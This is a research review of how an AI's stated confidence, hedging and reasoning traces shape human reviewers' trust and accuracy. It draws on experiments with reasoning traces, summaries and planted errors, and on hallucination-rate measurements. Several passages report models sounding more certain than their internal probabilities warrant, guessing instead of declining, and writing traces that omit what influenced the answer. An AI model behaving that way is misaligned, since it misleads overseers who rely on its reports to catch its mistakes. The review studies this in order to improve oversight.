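When a reviewer can't check an answer, the AI's stated confidence may be her only clue to how much to trust it. People follow confident advice more readily, whether from a person or an AI. This helps them only if the advisor tends to be more confident when right than when wrong. Even then, knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the reviewer can find a better one.

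### Why confident people are persuasive

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisors who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. This is an example of the confidence heuristic, in which people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. According to *Trust is a two way street* (2025), people do this even though confidence is at best weakly related to accuracy, and even when advisors exaggerate their confidence to win influence.

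Stated confidence doesn't sway everyone equally. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation left little room for doubt. An advisor who claims to be sure when nobody could be may not have understood the question.

Confidence can also backfire when a source turns out to have made a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, people at first found the confident witness more credible than the unconfident one, but this reversed when they learned that both had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude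 from similar experiments that people assume confidence is informative until they see evidence of how well it matches accuracy.

A reviewer can lose trust in an overconfident AI this way only if they learn of its mistake and remember how sure it sounded. The forensic analyst might hear about one or two mistakes a year, so they would rarely have the chance to do this.

### Learning whose confidence to follow

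Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people can learn this without feedback. Their 46 participants repeatedly judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisors. Each advisor said "I'm sure" half the time and "I think" the other half. The table shows how many of every ten pieces of advice were right.

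| | Right when "sure" | Right when "I think" | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, informative confidence | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 80% |
| Accurate, uninformative confidence | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Less accurate, informative confidence | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% |
| Less accurate, uninformative confidence | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% |

When the accurate advisor with informative confidence says "I'm sure", the chance that the advice is right rises from 80% to 100%, but the same words from the accurate advisor with uninformative confidence don't change the chance. The less accurate advisor with informative confidence could be the most useful, because there are only two boxes to choose from. Someone who knew this advisor's habits could follow the advice after every "I'm sure", choose the other box after every "I think", and be right 90% of the time.

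Pescetelli and Yeung found that participants gave more weight to accurate advisors and to advisors whose confidence was informative, and that feedback made no reliable difference to either tendency. But when they analyzed the groups with and without feedback separately, only participants with feedback reliably gave extra weight to "I'm sure" from advisors whose confidence was informative. Participants without feedback leaned the same way, and with 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

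People without feedback seem to have judged the advisor by their own confidence instead. If someone is sure of an answer and the advisor contradicts it, the advisor is probably wrong. Even agreement alone is informative when the two make unrelated mistakes. A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate advisor in 62% of cases and with a 60%-accurate advisor in 54%.

This method fails when an advisor shares the person's mistakes. In a second experiment, one advisor was right only 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time. Participants who got no feedback rated advisors who often agreed with them as more competent, and their ratings didn't reliably reflect accuracy. Software that works from the same files as the analyst could gain her trust by confirming her errors.

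### The cost of taking 90% at its word

Suppose an AI states 90% confidence in each of its answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, but only 70% of the answers are right. A reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree on about 38 questions in 100, and she will be right on 24 of those. If she knew the AI's true record, she would keep her own answers and get 80 right. If she believes the stated 90%, she will follow the AI whenever they disagree and get only 70 right.

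Suppose another reviewer can't answer the questions herself but can pay $20 for a check that always reveals the truth, and approving a wrong answer costs $100. Checking saves money on average when an answer has less than an 80% chance of being right. The AI's stated confidence is 90%, so she skips the checks and expects mistakes to cost her $1,000 per 100 answers. Only 70% of the answers are right, so mistakes actually cost her $3,000, while checking every answer would have cost $2,000.

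Overconfidence doesn't always change what she should do. If approving a wrong answer cost $500, she would check everything even at a stated confidence of 90%. If it cost $50, checking wouldn't be worth it even at the true accuracy of 70%. The inflated figure does harm when it moves an answer across her threshold for checking.

Suppose an AI states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 70 of them are right. An overseer who kept records could learn to read "90%" as 70%, but she still couldn't use the stated confidence to find the 30 wrong answers, because it is the same for every answer.

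### Useful confidence, unchanged decisions

Some early experiments used simple prediction models whose confidence was well calibrated and varied. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Some also learned how often the AI was right about similar people, such as eight times out of ten.

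People who saw the AI's confidence figures switched to its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the figures, people switched about equally often at every confidence level. So the figures helped people decide when to trust the AI, but they didn't make the final predictions significantly more accurate.

People and the AI found the same cases hard, but people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The AI was more accurate at every level of confidence, so no rule based only on its confidence could have beaten following it every time. Participants who distrusted an unsure AI fell back on judgments that were even worse. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already. Similarly, in Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probabilities did about as well as the AI alone.

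Zhang and colleagues also gave some participants the person's marital status and told them that the AI didn't have it. This extra information made no significant difference to how often they followed the AI or how accurate they were. But it was of little use, since the AI was almost as accurate without it (83% on a test set, compared with 84% with it). A reviewer who has a custody record that exonerates a suspect has far more to gain from learning that the AI is unsure.

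### What readers infer from a model's wording

Chatbots usually don't display a confidence figure, so readers infer one from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' inferences with the models' internal probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 gave to each answer option. For trivia questions, they asked a small version of GPT-4o whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

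The table reports calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (percentage points)** | | | |
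| Model's internal probability | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Readers, ordinary explanation | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| Model's internal probability | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Readers, ordinary explanation | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Readers, wording matched to the model | 69% | 65% | 69% |

The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but little of that information reached people who read the ordinary explanations. For the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. Part of this overestimate may be due to the choice of questions, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came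 from, so participants who expected a chatbot to perform as well as usual would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and these phrases strongly affected readers' confidence. Longer explanations also made readers more confident. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra text didn't improve discrimination, which was 54% with long explanations and 57% when readers saw only the answer and the phrase about certainty.

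To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings for which the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability. With GPT-3.5, for example, "not sure" counted as a match at or below 65% and "sure" above 75%. Both measures improved for all three models. The researchers chose these cutoffs because they gave good results on the same data, which somewhat overstates the benefit. However, people reading GPT-3.5's explanations still did better than with ordinary explanations when the researchers averaged over all the cutoffs they tried.

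Matched wording did not improve people's answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was correct on about 39% of those questions. As in the income experiment, people who learned that an answer was doubtful had nothing better to replace it with. An overseer may be in a stronger position, because she can reject the output, order a check or pass the case to a specialist without knowing the right answer.

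Steyvers and colleagues suggest one reason explanations sound more confident than the model's probabilities warrant. After a model produces an answer, it may continue with the text that best fits that answer, which tends to be a firm argument for it.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Small changes in wording can have large effects on reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the figures are multiples of 4%, so each may come from only about 25 responses, and the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance.

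People were much less sensitive to hedges in more realistic answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, which they could research however they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

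People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI 75% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw no hedges, and they answered more questions correctly (73% compared with 64%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these weren't statistically significant. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so this doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. People without the AI answered 74% of questions correctly, which was at least as good as any group with it.

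The next table compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group, with discrimination and acceptance bias calculated from the acceptance rates.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92% | 56% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89% | 48% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 95% | 67% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
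| Impersonal group, hedge | 83% | 52% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Hedges mainly made people less willing to accept the AI's answers. This improved people's accuracy because half the answers were wrong. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, random first-person hedges would lower their accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 56%.

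An AI that hedged mostly when it was wrong would help people more. But even if it had hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, people who reacted as these participants did would still have accepted about half of the wrong answers, though they might have become more careful once they noticed the pattern.

Some participants treated a hedge as a reason to investigate. Those who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of unhedged ones. They were also less inclined to use the system in future, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such wording even when it makes users more accurate.

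### How often current models guess

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may express confidence differently. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Mielke and colleagues in which phrases like "obviously" and "I'm not sure" matched models' accuracy poorly. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes a related measure of how often current models give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know.

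Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the firm's test. It consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search or other tools, and their instructions tell them to answer only if confident. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

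so it shows how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it doesn't get fully right.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October and removed those that had become too easy, so the higher rate doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did in September.

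The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and none partly right. At a rate of 59%, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline 16, so about 28% of the answers a reader saw would be wrong. At a rate of 4%, it would give one or two wrong answers, or about 3% of those the reader saw. An answer is therefore more reassuring if the model usually declines when it doesn't know.

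But the rate doesn't measure stated confidence. The test doesn't collect probabilities, and a wrong answer counts the same whether the model wrote "perhaps" or "certainly". The rate therefore can't show whether a model sounds less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Models may also guess more often in ordinary use, because most users don't tell them to answer only when confident.

A direct measurement would compare the confidence that models express with how often they are right. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) provides some of what this requires, including a set of human-annotated sentences and a comparison of how several models express confidence in words. For the forensic analyst, the most useful comparison would use her own software and cases like hers, since a model that declines questions about contract law when it should may still express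 high confidence in a false match.

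## What changes when reviewers read the model's reasoning trace?

Because a model writes its reasoning trace before the answer, the trace may contain doubts and dead ends that could warn a reviewer of a mistake. In three recent experiments, people who saw a model's reasoning trusted the AI more or agreed with it more often, but the effect on the quality of their decisions ranged from a possible improvement to a decline.

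One problem from the experiment by Palod and colleagues shows how a trace differs from a summary and an after-the-fact explanation. DeepSeek R1 had to evaluate an integral. Its trace contains a shortcut, several passages questioning whether it is valid, a proof that it is, the calculation, another check of the shortcut, and deliberation about how to format the answer. The summary, which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote, keeps the shortcut and the result but omits the doubts about the shortcut. DeepSeek V3's after-the-fact explanation looks like a textbook solution.

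### One set of answers, five displays

Palod and colleagues paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgment of whether R1's answer was right. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger set. The table shows results for all five displays, with discrimination and acceptance bias calculated from the acceptance rates.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
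|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly as many of the wrong ones. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that traces, like one-sided explanations, are "persuasive but not informative". If the traces had persuaded people without informing them, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen too. The one-sided explanations fit the conclusion slightly better, since people who read them also accepted about four points more of the wrong answers.

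The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer, 41.9% with traces, 43.6% with summaries, 43.9% with one-sided explanations and 40.9% with two-sided ones. Every display reduced false trust, although Palod and colleagues say that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. They suggest that the answer-only figure is high because participants knew too little to judge a bare answer, which would mean that the explanations helped them.

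But the experiment is too small to establish this benefit. Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the paper reports no significance tests. Reviewers who saw the trace had a d′ 0.42 higher than those who saw only the answer. The margin of error is about 0.5 even if we treat every judgment as independent, so the real benefit could be large or nonexistent. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 75 people per group, or more if each person's judgments tend to go the same way. The increase in acceptance of right answers is less likely to be chance (p is about 0.03, again treating judgments as independent), but with so many possible comparisons, one result like this is weak evidence.

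### Readers who felt that the trace helped

After each judgment, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces and 83% of the one-sided explanations, which V3 had written without seeing R1's reasoning. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also found that people rated R1's raw traces as harder to interpret than summaries or after-the-fact explanations, and reported more mental demand, effort and frustration when reading the traces.

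From the percentages in Palod and colleagues' paper, we can work out how these ratings related to people's decisions about the answers.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trace seemed helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Trace did not seem helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted almost every answer and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (d′ = 0.20). They distinguished them much better when they didn't find the trace helpful (d′ = 0.82). This doesn't prove that finding a trace helpful made people careless, because they rated the trace after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to call the reasoning behind it helpful.

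An organization shouldn't judge a reasoning display by asking reviewers whether they find it useful. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, a study of six reasoning formats with 50 participants. Participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they found planted errors more easily in a simple chain of thought.

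### Arguments for and against an answer

For the two-sided explanations, V3 wrote up to 250 words on why an answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. Both these explanations and the summaries led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, although Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided explanations as the only display that did so. People told right answers from wrong ones about as well with two-sided explanations as with traces. The seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided explanations could easily be due to chance.

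If we take the averages at face value, traces and two-sided explanations led to equally accurate judgments only because half the answers were right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, trace readers would judge 72% of answers correctly, compared with 66% for readers of two-sided explanations. But trace readers would still approve more of the wrong answers.

The integral problem shows a weakness of two-sided explanations. R1's answer was right, so V3 had no real mistake to report and instead listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one-half. A model told to argue against an answer will usually find something to write. By the Bayesian standard, the objections deserve weight only if they tend to look stronger when the answer is wrong, but a reader who can't do the calculus may be unable to tell a real objection from a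 hypothetical one.

Other research on this kind of explanation is mixed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people relied less on wrong predictions when they saw reasons against the AI's view. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found about as much over-reliance with contrastive explanations as with one-sided ones. But those contrastive explanations argued that the AI's suggestion was better than an alternative, such as the choice a person was likely to make, so they gave people reasons to doubt their own judgment instead of the AI's. Over-reliance was no lower when people had made their own choice first, perhaps because the explanation then directly addressed that choice.

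### Hiring with knowledge that the AI lacks

Unlike the students in Palod and colleagues' experiment, the forensic analyst with a custody record has important information that the software lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether people still use such private knowledge after seeing an AI's reasoning.

The study's 752 participants played hiring managers who judged 40 job candidates. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula based on all three determined whether hiring the candidate was correct. Fit counted the most. Participants didn't know the formula and had to infer the pattern from ten past decisions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro based its recommendations on the same ten decisions but was never given the fit ratings.

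For the first 20 candidates, participants didn't see the fit ratings either. For the other 20 they did, and Chen and colleagues told them that the AI lacked this information. Participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, then made a final one. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and received no feedback. One group saw no reasoning, one saw a single paragraph and one saw a longer version with three reasons. The group that saw no reasoning watched an "AI is thinking" animation for as long as the single paragraph took to appear, so a longer wait can't explain the difference between those two groups.

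| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without private knowledge | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with private knowledge | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from private knowledge (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Once people had private knowledge, they agreed with the AI less often and made much better decisions. But those who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about four points more often than those who didn't, and gained less from their private knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe this as reasoning crowding out private knowledge. The evidence for both differences in agreement is strong (p < 0.001). The evidence for the smaller gain is weaker for brief reasoning (p = 0.042) than for extensive reasoning (p = 0.002).

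The result is especially relevant to oversight because the effect appeared despite two common safeguards. Participants committed to a decision before seeing the AI's, and they knew exactly what the AI had missed. The effect was modest, however. Seeing the reasoning increased agreement with the AI by about one decision in 25, and people who saw it kept more than 80% of the benefit of their private knowledge.

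The loss may also be smaller than the table suggests. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two phases, and Chen and colleagues note that reasoning slightly improved decisions in the first phase, when following the AI was a good policy. This left the groups that saw reasoning less room to gain. If the only effect of extensive reasoning in the first phase was to turn some disagreements into agreements, it raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points, the increase in agreement. At least 1.2 of the missing 3.2 points would then reflect worse decisions in the second phase. For brief reasoning, the figure is at least 0.7 of 2.0 points.

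All participants also did the phases in the same order. They first spent 20 rounds with an AI that was better at the task than they were, then faced candidates they knew more about than the AI did. Some of the extra agreement in the second phase could be a habit from the first.

### What the hiring managers actually read

Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw reasoning naturally contains inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, which could help readers judge it. But the researchers had a language model rewrite the reasoning for participants, because the original was too long. For the extensive version, they told the model to give three reasons supporting the decision, in the first person, as if it were still working it out. For the brief version, they told it not to give any conclusion such as "difficult to decide".

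The experiment therefore tested a one-sided argument in the style of a trace. Its results are poor evidence about raw traces, but better evidence about the edited reasoning in commercial products. The longer version may have been no more persuasive than the short one because both supported the same decision and contained no doubts.

In one example of what the rewriting could hide, the AI recommended rejecting a candidate rated 1 for education and 3 for experience. Its main reason was that the company had once rejected someone with the same experience and much better education. But the same ten past decisions included a successful candidate with equally good education and less experience, as well as two candidates with identical ratings, only one of whom got the job. The most likely explanation for these contradictions is personality fit, which the AI couldn't see.

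Participants could have noticed this, because Chen and colleagues had shown them the ten past decisions again before the second phase, this time with the fit ratings. They could have checked whether the rejected candidate in the AI's argument was simply a bad fit, which would have made the argument worth little. But they would have had to connect the argument with information that wasn't in it. The forensic analyst faces a similar difficulty when a page of reasoning about writing style leaves out where the suspect's phone was.

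### Law-school questions and inflated self-assessments

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (*Explaining Too Much?*, 2026) gave 559 people ten LSAT-style logic questions. Participants had to consult an AI chatbot on each question before giving their own answer. Depending on the group, the chatbot showed only its answer, its answer with a summary of its reasoning, or a full trace followed by a button that revealed the answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI models alone scored five out of ten. At the end, participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

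| | Answer alone | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of the score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People who saw summaries trusted the AI more than those who saw only answers, but they did no better on the questions. This is the experiment's most reliable comparison because both groups used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, found a large improvement when people read ChatGPT's comments on every option of similar questions. A summary of how a model reached one answer may give readers less to compare.

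People who saw full traces scored significantly lower than both other groups. But those traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 provides only summaries. Although the two models' scores on the ten questions matched, their writing and mistakes may not have been equally convincing. The groups also differed in the button, which Fernandes and colleagues added to make people engage with the reasoning before they saw the answer. They argue that this should have helped, but it also means that some participants may have answered without ever seeing what the AI chose.

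The total scores don't show why the full-trace group did worse. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored about five, and this group came closest to that. This fits the researchers' view that the traces replaced people's own thinking. But people would also score lower if they missed some of the AI's correct answers, which a long trace with a hidden answer could cause. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how often each group accepted right and wrong answers.

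Participants' descriptions of how they used the AI are slightly more informative. About 35% of those with full traces described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of those with summaries. About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described working out their own answer and then comparing it with the AI's. Differences of this size could be due to chance. Around one in ten of the full-trace group complained that the traces were too long or confusing, and some asked the chatbot for a shorter version, which gave them something like the summaries the other group saw.

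### Do fluent traces make people overconfident?

All three groups overestimated their scores by about two questions, even though Fernandes and colleagues offered a small bonus for an accurate estimate. People who thought they had done well scored barely higher than people who thought they had done badly (correlation at most 0.10 in each group). Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person were compared at random, the right one had the higher confidence rating only 56 to 59% of the time, and neither kind of reasoning reliably changed this.

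Fernandes and colleagues attribute the overconfidence partly to processing fluency, where people mistake the ease of reading something for understanding it. As evidence, they cite that both groups who saw reasoning found the system more interesting and exciting than the answer-only group did, and that people who rated it higher overestimated their scores more.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The full-trace group had the largest overestimate because its members scored lower, while their average estimate was almost identical to that of people who saw no reasoning. The explanation therefore has to account for why they didn't notice that they were doing worse. In the researchers' statistical model, the system's appeal accounts for only about 0.14 of the 0.70-question difference between these two groups. Participants also rated the system after finishing, so believing they had done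 well may have made them like it more. Finally, the complaints about long traces suggest that a system can be exciting without its text being easy to read.

People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while working with the AI overestimated their scores more than others did. The correlation was weak (0.18), but it suggests that organizations may not be able to identify careful reviewers by asking them how careful they are.

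### Where the experiments agree and where they clash

All three experiments suggest that people view an AI more favorably when they can see its reasoning. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 64.5% of answers with a trace and 57.3% without one. Chen and colleagues' participants agreed with the AI more often, and Fernandes and colleagues' participants trusted it more. Marusich and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found the same tendency with ordinary explanations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that a language model's explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers and miss more of its mistakes than passages from the source document did.

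People do respond to what the reasoning contains. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, asked 68 people to accept or reject an AI's answers to factual questions. They accepted 94% of answers when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it contained a flaw. But noticing a flaw didn't necessarily lead to a better decision. In the paper's example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, but its reasoning places Miami in California. Someone who rejected the answer because of that mistake would have been wrong to do so. Expressions of certainty or doubt made a larger difference than the flaw did. People accepted 96% of answers with a sentence expressing certainty and 84% with one expressing doubt.

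Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether seeing a model's reasoning improves decisions. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read the traces may have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while Chen and colleagues' participants made less use of what they knew. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, full traces were associated with lower scores, and summaries made no difference.

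One possible explanation is that reasoning helps people who have little other information but distracts those who already know something useful. The students facing entrance-exam problems had few ways to judge a bare answer, so even an imperfect trace could add information. The hiring managers already had the most important fact, which the AI couldn't account for in its argument. Many of the people answering logic questions could solve some of them without help, since all three groups scored higher than the AI.

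Palod and colleagues' data offer a little support for this explanation. Before each judgment, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they couldn't, 59% of their judgments were correct with a trace and 47% with only the answer. When they said they knew the answer immediately, 64% were correct with a trace and 80% with only the answer. But the percentages imply that the 64% comes from only 11 judgments, so the reversal may be chance.

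If the explanation is correct, a reasoning display that helps a novice could make an expert reviewer less useful. That would be bad for oversight, because organizations often appoint human reviewers for knowledge that the AI lacks. To test this, researchers would need to give the same traces, and summaries of them, to people with and without relevant knowledge, and record their decisions about right and wrong answers separately. So far, the evidence that summaries improve decisions is weak. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who read summaries were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones in Palod and colleagues' small experiment, but scored no higher in Fernandes and colleagues' much larger one.

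## What do readers miss or misread in a reasoning trace?

A reviewer who accepts a wrong answer after reading the model's reasoning may have overlooked a mistake in the text, or the text may have contained no sign of one. In experiments with planted errors, people found most contradictions and invented details when researchers asked them to look, but they missed most gaps in the argument. Gaps matter especially because traces often leave out things that influenced the model's answer. Traces can also contain mistakes that had no effect on the answer, so a reader who finds one may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

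### Gaps, contradictions and invented details

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people find errors in reasoning about moral questions. Each of the 800 participants saw one image with a short description of a social situation, step-by-step reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4V, and a verdict that the behavior was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest to remove a step, introduce a contradiction or add a detail that was in neither the image nor the description. In the table, discrimination compares each type of flawed reasoning with sound reasoning.

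| | Reported an error | Discrimination (d′) | Agreed with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trusted the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Suppose half of the traces that an overseer receives contain a contradiction. If she reads as these participants did and finds no error, the chance that the trace is sound rises from 50% to 73%. If half of them have a missing step instead, the chance rises only to 58%. To notice a missing step, the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page, whereas contradictions and invented details are in the text.

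Some of the gaps people missed may have been harmless. Readers fill in steps that seem too obvious to mention, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have done so here. But when GPT-5.2 analyzed unedited reasoning from six models, omissions were also the most common error it found.

The experiment may overstate how many errors people notice in ordinary use. After reading, each participant first had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. That question suggests there may be one, and a reviewer who approves an AI's output usually gets no such prompt. Park and colleagues nevertheless consider this a measure of spontaneous scrutiny, partly because the results held up when they excluded the fastest responses. The experiment could also understate how many errors professional reviewers notice, since they have more reason to check carefully than someone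 earning an hourly rate for an online task.

### Agreement and confident wording

People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (correlation −0.29), and so were people who trusted the system more (−0.45). Liking the conclusion may have made people read less critically, or noticing an error may have made them like the conclusion less. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the order of the questions gives some support to the second, because participants rated their agreement and trust after saying whether there was an error.

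Participants who missed a flaw in the reasoning trusted the system almost as much as those who saw sound reasoning. Their average trust rating was 3.12, compared with 3.23 for sound reasoning and 1.99 among those who noticed the flaw. Of the people who saw reasoning with a missing step, 27.5% both missed the gap and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. The figure was 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. Most of this difference arises because people miss gaps more often. Among those who missed an error, the share who gave such a high rating ranged only from 39% to 47% across error types.

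Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while trust and agreement barely changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize reasoning less. But people reported errors in about 58% of flawed traces overall, so these lower averages appear to include sound traces too. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not the errors were real, without making them much worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. Error reports fell most for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording did cause people to miss some real errors.

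### The layouts that people prefer

Readers do not always prefer the layouts in which they find errors most easily. Lim and colleagues compared six formats by having GPT-5 answer arithmetic, logic and factual questions in each. They kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, then planted a single error in some of the traces. The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, had to identify the faulty step or say there was none.

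| | Chose it as their favorite | Saw an error in a correct trace | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
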